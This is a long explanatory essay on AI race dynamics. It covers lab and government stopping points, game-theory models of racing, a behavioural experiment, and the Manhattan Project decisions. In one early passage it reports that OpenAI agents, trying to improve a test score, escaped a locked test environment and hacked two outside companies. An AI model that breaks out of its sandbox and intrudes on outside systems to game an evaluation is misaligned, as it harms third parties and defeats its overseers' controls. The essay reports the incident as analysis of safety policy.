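# Whether to proceed: how AI lab leaders and regulators weigh safety, commercial competition and geopolitics

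## The decision to proceed and the three pressures on it

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. A small number of companies, known in the field as labs, train such models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For every new model, somebody has to decide whether to train it, whether to let employees use it and whether to sell it. Physicists, presidents, aircraft makers and legislators faced similar decisions about earlier technologies, from the hydrogen bomb to the supersonic airliner. They often had good reason to think that the technology might do serious harm, and also some reason to think that a rival would build it if they did not.

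Lab leaders talk about this conflict openly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions", the pressure to outpace rival companies or nations, can lead to reckless decisions (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

### Where a lab can stop

Labs train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and software rewards it when it succeeds. Employees then start using the model for practical work, followed later by customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

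A lab that stops before a training run can't easily justify the decision with evidence, because no one has yet seen what the model can do. Anthropic still delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A lab can also stop partway. In August 2026 OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

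Labs should decide separately whether to use a model internally, because it can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test. The August pause described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* was a response to that incident and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

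Of the points where a lab can stop, the public notices the one before release. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A lab can still withdraw a model after release if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published open weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to run or alter.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties these stops to measured capability. A model at the "High" level, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. This is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work continues.

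### Who decides inside a lab

Under the same framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI turned the board's Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. This describes version 2 of the framework, but Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

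Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report on the risks of the company's models and decide what to develop and deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing the board. The difference is that the board and the Trust must both give explicit approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the point that other companies' systems pose the danger anyway. It is uncertain how much this constrains the two executives, since the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, presumably including whether the argument about rivals plays "a major role".

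Neither document gives investors a vote on a release, but a chief executive who will need to raise more capital has to consider their reaction beforehand. Safety staff cannot block a release either. They can advise, report a breach, resign or go public. Anthropic commits to showing its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so a good number of people would know if the published version left out something important.

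### Where a government can stop

Governments have other stopping points, and different officials hold them.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The legislature, usually on a proposal from the executive | A project that the state pays for |
| Licensing | A regulatory agency, under a statute | A product before it goes on sale or into service |
| Recall or grounding | Usually the same agency | A product already in use |
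| Export permission | The executive; for advanced chips in the United States, chiefly the Commerce Department | A sale to a foreign buyer |
| Law | The legislature, usually with the executive's assent | Conduct by every company within its reach |

A government can end a state weapons programme by cutting off its funds, but a lab with private investors would carry on. Licensing and law can impose the same delay on every domestic competitor at once, which no chief executive can do. They apply to foreign companies only if those companies want to do business in the country. Laws also change what labs do without stopping their work. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

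### Three pressures

Much of the harm that safety measures are meant to prevent would fall on outsiders. Economists call this an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. In OpenAI's framework, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Few of the victims would be shareholders, and OpenAI would pay for only part of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, but it pays for nearly all of the precautions. After the July break-ins, it expanded its monitoring, which takes an estimated 20% more computing power for the monitored model activity, and Help Net Security reported significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research.

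Labs compete commercially for revenue, capital and staff. Customers who leave for a better model may not return, investors judge a lab partly by its latest model, and researchers can move to whichever company leads. The money at stake now extends well beyond the labs, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders also defend competition as a public good, arguing that it gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power.

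Geopolitics concerns what a rival state gains. For American labs and officials that state is usually China, and Axios described a fear among them that a one-sided slowdown would cede the frontier to China. People often confuse this with commercial pressure, since both are expressed as "we cannot fall behind". But if every American lab stopped for the same month, none would lose customers to another, while China might gain a month. If one American lab stopped alone and another overtook it, the lab that stopped would lose money, but the United States might lose nothing.

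Each of the three pressures can favor either proceeding or waiting. Safety can be a reason to proceed. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be right, but it is also very convenient for a lab to believe, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". Geopolitics can be a reason to wait, because a rival state may steal or copy a model that its developer rushed out with poor security.

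### What a month costs

Suppose a lab has finished a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. (All the figures here are invented.) The safety team estimates a 2% chance that somebody will use it for a major attack, and thinks another month of work on safeguards would halve that chance. An attack would do $20 billion of damage, and the lab would pay a tenth of that. Waiting a month therefore prevents an expected $200 million of damage (1% of $20 billion), but saves the lab itself only $20 million. A competitor is about to launch a comparable model, and the sales team expects to lose $150 million if the lab launches a month late. The best lab in a rival state is four months behind.

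Waiting looks worthwhile for everyone taken together, because the damage it prevents exceeds the lost sales, and much of the lost revenue goes to the competitor rather than disappearing. But the lab itself would lose $130 million on balance by waiting. Its chief executive could therefore choose to launch now without being reckless, just by counting only her own company's money, as her investors expect her to.

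Her decision depends heavily on what she expects the competitor to do. If a common rule held both labs back for the same month, customers would have no better alternative, and the lost sales might shrink to $10 million. Waiting would then cost the lab less than the $20 million it saves. If the competitor instead launches on time with weak safeguards, attackers can use its model, and waiting a month will no longer prevent the full $200 million of damage. Commentators often describe the situation without a common rule as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

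OpenAI's framework covers that last possibility with a competitor clause, a provision that lets a lab relax a requirement because of what rivals do or how close they are. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. Under that wording, fear that a competitor might release one is not enough. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

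A month's delay may also cut the lead over a rival state from four months to three. The lab would lose almost no sales as a result, and any harm would fall on its own country. For the chief executive, the geopolitical loss is therefore also an externality, but one that counts against waiting. It is hard for her to estimate, because she would need to know how far behind the foreign lab is, whether a government could do anything useful with an extra month, and how much foreign engineers would learn from her model once it was on sale.

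### Two explanations of the same decision

The structural explanation is that incentives would produce the same decision whoever held the post. A more cautious chief executive would still face the same $130 million and the same competitor. The personal explanation is that identifiable people with room to choose made the decision, often on false beliefs about their rivals. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, drew on both explanations when he spoke to Axios. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said, but he also said "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", because in his view the companies had spent years stalling regulation that would have bound all of them. The two remarks are compatible if people help create the incentives they later use as an excuse, so it matters how far back one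 looks for the decision.

Executives have an obvious motive to prefer the structural explanation, and their critics have one to prefer the personal explanation, so what people did is better evidence than what either group says about motives. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in 2026 that cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone. Yet in September of that year OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models without waiting for anyone else, and afterwards cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A unilateral pause is therefore possible, though competition may limit how long one can last.

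Changes of leadership are the closest thing to an experiment on whether incentives or individuals determine the decision. If a new president or chief executive faces the same rivals and reverses the policy, incentives did not dictate it. A series of leaders who all decide the same way supports the structural explanation, but boards and investors choose successors and may choose people who already want to proceed. Their similar decisions would then reflect that selection as much as the pressure of the job.

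Whether an AI lab's leaders can refuse a request and whether refusing changes the outcome are separate questions that need separate evidence. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic's leaders clearly had room to refuse, but the Pentagon found another supplier the same day. The commercial effects on Anthropic were mixed, as Axios noted that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal.

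At about the same time, in February 2026, those leaders replaced the promise in Anthropic's original policy to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Their main argument was that Anthropic would otherwise fall behind less careful developers, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) maintains that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit. The same people, facing the same competitors, resisted one pressure and yielded to another. A structural explanation can account for this only if the two pressures differed in strength.

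The rival's actual conduct is also evidence, though it often comes to light only years later. If the rival was racing, the fear was justified, which supports the structural explanation. If it wasn't, the decision rested on a mistake, but that alone doesn't prove the personal explanation, because sometimes nobody could have known better. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders say they chose their September pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Judging such a decision depends on whether the people making it could have found out what their rivals were doing, and whether they tried.

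### Four questions for each case

1. Who could have stopped? A title is not enough. The person needs a power that worked in practice, at a time when stopping was still possible.
2. What did the people deciding believe about the rival, and what was true? The useful evidence is what they wrote or heard at the time, set against what the rival was in fact doing.
3. What would stopping have cost, and whom? A loss to a company's shareholders, a loss to its engineers' careers and a loss to national security are different costs, and the person who invokes one may be worried about another.
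4. What followed? A competitor may have stepped in or held back, and the people who refused may have kept their posts or lost them. Whether the harm arrived matters too, though a lucky outcome does not make the original decision a sound one.

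## What models and experiments say about racing and risk

A lab leader who says that stopping would only help a competitor is making a claim about payoffs, meaning what the lab gets if it races or holds back, given what the competitor does. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, to work out what follows from those payoffs, but not to check whether the payoffs are right.

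### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two labs each choose between holding back and racing. Each cell below gives Lab A's payoff and then Lab B's, and a higher number is better. In numbers, a prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 4 by racing instead of 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

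Now change a single payoff, the reward for racing while the other lab holds back, from 4 to 2. A lab might value that outcome less because it would be risking a disaster for the sake of a few months' extra sales. The result is an assurance game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each lab now prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, but a lab that holds back alone still does worst. Each lab's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so A should hold back if p is above one half.

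The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains by racing even if it is sure its competitor will hold back, so stopping it takes a penalty or a binding rule. In an assurance game, good evidence that the competitor is holding back may be enough. Lab leaders who say they would slow down if others did are describing an assurance game, but a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same thing.

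### Lead and enmity

Real labs can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that choice, and many later papers on AI races use its model as their starting point.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, meaning how much a team minds another team winning. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

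Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and give the leader a lead of 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues state the solution for this case in a few lines, and it is easy to reconstruct:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by dropping its own safety below s − 0.2. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − 0.2.
2. If the trailing team lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e).
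3. It will therefore undercut the leader whenever s − 0.2 is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > 0.2/e.
4. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which undercutting doesn't pay. This is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The trailing team could win by dropping its safety to 0.2, but it gains nothing by doing so, because winning that way and standing aside (0.4 × 0.5) are both worth 0.2 to it. At an enmity of 1, standing aside is worth nothing to the trailing team, so it will cut its safety to win as long as its AI has any chance of working. The leader's safety therefore falls to 0.2. Doubling the enmity raises the probability of disaster from 60% to 80%, even though neither team's skill has changed. If enmity were 0.2 or lower, the leader could choose total safety and still win.

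The leader in this model would like to take more precautions but can't, which is a pure case of the structural explanation. But its choice also depends on how far ahead it thinks it is. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader whose real lead is 0.4 could choose a safety level of 0.8. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.2, it will choose 0.4, needlessly raising the probability of disaster from 20% to 60%.

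Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each has a random capability between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas then give a 0% probability of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. If a team doesn't know any capabilities, cutting its precautions a little only slightly improves its chance of winning, and makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, but a team that knows a competitor is close behind has to cut its precautions a lot to stay ahead.

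This result doesn't always hold, even within the model. At low enmity, the teams can be safer when they know both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two effects of revealing a rival's capability. Teams compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. It also suggests that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes winning much more likely.

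### Why secrecy can also be dangerous

The teams in the 2016 model choose their precautions once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, improves at a fixed rate, g, below the firms' maximum speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. The firms can avoid this risk by pacing, or advancing only as fast as safety improves.

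The firms' behaviour depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profit from it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard. The profit depends on α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing breaks down |
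| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; the plan of always racing breaks down |

In one worked case, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing straight away. A leader that expects its rival to race therefore races too, for a gain of about 1.5%, but it would pace if it expected its rival to pace. This is an assurance game, so two firms with the same technology and motives could end up either both racing or both pacing.

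In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater and firms are more patient. The firms count only their own lost profits and ignore losses to the rest of society. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took those losses into account.

The analysis then adds secrecy, so that each firm sees its rival's AI models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks the pace can build a lead during the delay, before its rival notices and starts racing too. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. If the delay is longer, each firm gains by cheating even though both would prefer that neither did, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

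This result is compatible with the apparently opposite 2016 result because the two models give competitors different information and different chances to act on it. Armstrong's teams learn how close their competitor is but can't reward or punish it later, so the leader can use the information only to decide how far to cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether their rival has kept to the pace, and they can respond. The older model is therefore the better guide if a single release will decide the race, and the newer one if labs expect a long series of releases. The two kinds of information could also be revealed separately. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a lab, could confirm that the lab had slowed down without disclosing how capable its models were.

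### How much of the hurry comes from competition

Labs might hurry for reasons other than fear of a competitor. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these reasons in a model of three labs. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated risk of catastrophe for a lab to accept the delay.

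| Reason to hurry | Reduction needed to offset it, per month |
|---|---|
| Discounting: money is worth more if it comes sooner | 0.25% |
| Externality: a lab bears only a third of the hazard its own speed adds | 0.50% |
| Contest: arriving earlier improves the odds of commercial leadership | 7.5% |
| Total for a racing lab | 8.3% |

A common rule that slowed all three labs would leave only the first reason, because no lab would gain or lose its place in the race and the rule would reflect the full hazard. In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% probability.

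These figures are illustrative, as Gan says. The contest's large share is close to an assumption, because Gan supposed that racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for everything the other two reasons can't explain. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The contest's share also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%. If the starting probability of catastrophe is 25%, the two figures are 69% and 20%.

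In the model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A unilateral slowdown therefore reduces the risk in this scenario but leaves most of it in place. Whether the rivals slow down or speed up depends on the model's assumptions. They respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the commercial prize is small enough relative to the rest of a lab's value.

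In the same model, stricter safety requirements can encourage labs to race harder. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise their research share to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

### When a safety rule helps

Han and colleagues found in *To regulate or not* (2019) that a rule making all AI developers more careful doesn't always benefit those developers. In their model, developers must complete a series of steps to dominate some field of AI. Careful developers spend more and move more slowly, while careless ones move faster but risk a setback that affects only themselves. A safety rule helps when each developer prefers to be careless even though all of them would do better if they were all careful. It is unnecessary if they would be careful anyway.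 When dominance is a distant prospect, a safety rule can also do harm, because under some conditions all developers would be better off taking more risk.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simplified race that Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, later ran with real people. Two players, each representing a company, repeatedly choose Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. Each choice also earns a small payoff:

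| | Competitor chooses Safe | Competitor chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units; if the players tie, each gets 50. Only the winner then risks a setback, which would wipe out everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the proportion of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set.

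Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68, less the risk of a setback. If players had only these two strategies, the maximum risk would determine which game they were in:

- Below about 13%, both do better if both choose Unsafe, and a safety rule would make both poorer.
- From 13% to 51% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule would help.
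- From 51% to 92% it is an assurance game, in which each is content to be safe if the other is.
- Above 92%, safety is the better choice whatever the other player does.

This counts only the players' own earnings, so a rule could be justified at a much lower risk if careless development also injured bystanders. Real players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe, which makes steady caution harder to sustain. Someone who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on will beat a consistently safe opponent by half a step at very little risk.

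### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. About 44% of the participants came from South Africa and 11% from Poland, and their average age was 28. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. The 100-unit prize was worth £2.

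| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. They expected more caution at a 90% risk than at 60% but found practically no difference (an effect size, Cohen's d, of −0.03, where 0.2 would count as small). They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand by letting each person pick one of six gambles, to predict who chose Unsafe, but it did not. The 10% condition, which they added later, produced more Unsafe choices than the other two, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32.

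The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis done after these failures. In one model, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the competitor had just done so. This looks like retaliation or self-defence, but some of it may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks. The type of analysis the researchers had registered, which lets pairs differ in their starting tendency to choose Unsafe, gave a much smaller estimate that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

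The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker still. In the most detailed model, each extra step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). Leaving out players' first-round choices makes this result statistically insignificant. In a simpler model, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment gives only tentative support for the idea that falling behind tempts people to take risks, although the idea may well be right.

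Every participant had a competitor and no comparison group played alone, so the experiment can't show how much competition reduced caution. It also left out harm to others, because a setback hurt only the winner. Losing kept a player safe, but a lab couldn't count on that if a competitor's model caused a catastrophe.

Companies and states differ from the players in ways that could change the result in either direction. An executive answers to a board and to courts, can negotiate with competitors, and will be in the same industry next year. None of this applied to the players, who had at most a few pounds at stake. On the other hand, they knew the exact risk and saw every move their competitor made, whereas a lab has to guess at both. The experiment shows that people will often choose the dangerous option in a race even when they aren't especially inclined to take risks, but it didn't test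 whether an organisation with lawyers, safety staff and months to deliberate would do the same.

### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Governments often reason about rival states as labs do about competitors. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the reasoning behind such proposals in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In their reading, supporters of racing believe that states are in a prisoner's dilemma and should therefore race whatever their rivals do.

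They first dispute the payoffs. Racing leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt, so a state that races accepts a greater risk of a catastrophe that would harm its own people too. They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as supporters of racing expect, since a lead in AI might not allow one state to dominate the others. If they are right about both, racing while the other side holds back could be worth less than mutual restraint, and the states would be in an assurance game.

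They also argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The usual table doesn't show this, because it holds the rival's choice fixed while the state considers its own. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, suppose the rival would hold back with a probability of 70% if it saw the state holding back, but only 10% if it saw the state racing. Restraint is then worth 2.1 on average (70% of 3), and racing is worth 1.3 (10% of 4 plus 90% of 1). With these invented probabilities, restraint is the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the rival can see it and respond in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose cooperation between states, and possibly deterrence, as alternatives to racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Dung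 also contributed to that paper, so it isn't independent support.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race between states in which the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would harm everyone. The states race however large the catastrophe would be. For example, if a rival is certain to go ahead, a state that holds back is still exposed to a catastrophe the rival causes. The size of the catastrophe therefore gives it little reason to hold back, while the disadvantage of coming second still gives it a reason to race.

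This reply assumes that a second racer adds little to the danger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues it adds a great deal, because a close pursuer forces the leader to cut its precautions. If one state dropped back, the rival's AI would be safer. But at an enmity of 1 the state that dropped back would gain nothing, because it regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster. The dispute therefore depends on how bad it would be to lose to this particular rival, and on whether the rival would race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are persuasive if losing is tolerable or the rival responds to restraint. They are much less persuasive to a government that believes neither, and such a government may have no good way to check its beliefs. The Americans who set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, for example, could not easily find out how far the Germans had got.

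## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1944–1952

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret programme to build an atomic bomb, sent a team called Alsos into Europe behind the Allied armies to look for German physicists and their papers. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team found documents indicating that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near having one. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war and had largely lost interest, but the Americans had kept racing against Germany for about two more years.

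The fear of a German bomb had been reasonable at the start, since German chemists had discovered in 1938 fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that powers an atomic bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called this fear the main reason American scientists had pushed for such a large programme. The seven scientists who wrote it worked at the project's Chicago branch, and said they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress "to the last day of the European war". The war in Europe ended in May 1945, six months after the discovery in Strasbourg that Germany was not building a bomb. Probably few of the seven had heard about this discovery, because the army tried to keep the bomb from Germany by telling people only what they needed to know for their own work.

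### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with the British team, did learn of it, and resigned. He explained why some 40 years later in *Rotblat Account*. His doubts began in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admits that he may not have recalled the exact words. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day on the Eastern Front. He also saw how long the work was taking the Americans, and reasoned that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to go home.

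The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could disprove the details, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Officially, he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

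Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. These scientists thought that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered these three groups a conscientious minority, and thought that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

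This is Rotblat's impression from conversations spread over decades, but it suggests that pressure alone did not keep scientists on the project. Only those worried about their careers were yielding to an incentive they would have liked to resist, while the curious wanted to finish the work. Rotblat's case shows that a scientist could leave, though his departure would have had little effect even if the security officers had let him talk. The project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, and the work he gave up could continue without him.

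### A target chosen early

The men in charge had never tied the bomb to Germany as closely as the scientists had. Groves wrote in an April 1945 memorandum that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" (collected in Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). He had an obvious interest in making the plan look consistent. But in May 1943 the committee supervising the project had already discussed the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as the best first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode.

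Henry Stimson, the secretary of war and Groves's civilian superior, conceded in February 1945 that he had never studied the coming campaign against Japan as he had the war in Europe, according to *Four Days in May*. In May he set up the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian body, to advise on the bomb and on atomic energy after the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) reports that Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Chicago laboratory, thought the committee's conclusion that the United States would use the bomb was settled beforehand. It also reports Groves's later explanation that the committee's purpose was less to give advice than to show that the War Department had not decided alone. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

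### Two warnings from Chicago

Ten days later, a committee led by James Franck, a German-born physicist and Nobel laureate, finished its report. The committee argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. The United States could not control the world's uranium either, since a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe, because a rival that feared falling behind might be tempted to strike first, and American industry and people were crowded into a few big cities. Without an international agreement, the committee wrote, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the United States revealed the weapon.

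Franck and colleagues opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan whether or not the Soviet Union would agree to control nuclear weapons. If an agreement was possible, they thought the United States should first show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island, because few governments would trust a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. If an agreement was impossible, they thought the United States should delay even the demonstration, so that rivals would enter the race later, unsure that a bomb would work, while America extended its lead. They made an exception if the public would not pay for further research without seeing a result, because America might then lose its lead by waiting.

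The scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Groves had thought it might take 20 years, and in July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The scientists had understood better than Groves or the CIA that the hardest secret to keep was that a bomb could be built. Their forecast did not prove that their remedy would have worked, and it also gave cautious officials a reason to hurry, because it meant that the American monopoly would be short.

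Stimson's scientific advisers disagreed with them. The Science Panel (1945) consisted of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They wanted the government to tell its allies, including the Soviet Union, about the project first, but cited an obligation to save American lives and could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel, according to *The Manhattan Project*. A test in the desert might fail, and even a success might not persuade the Japanese army. But nobody studied what a demonstration would need to look like, and the committee had little reason to commission such a study because it had already recommended an attack. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the committee, also disagreed with the recommendation, and on 27 June he proposed giving Japan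 a preliminary warning.

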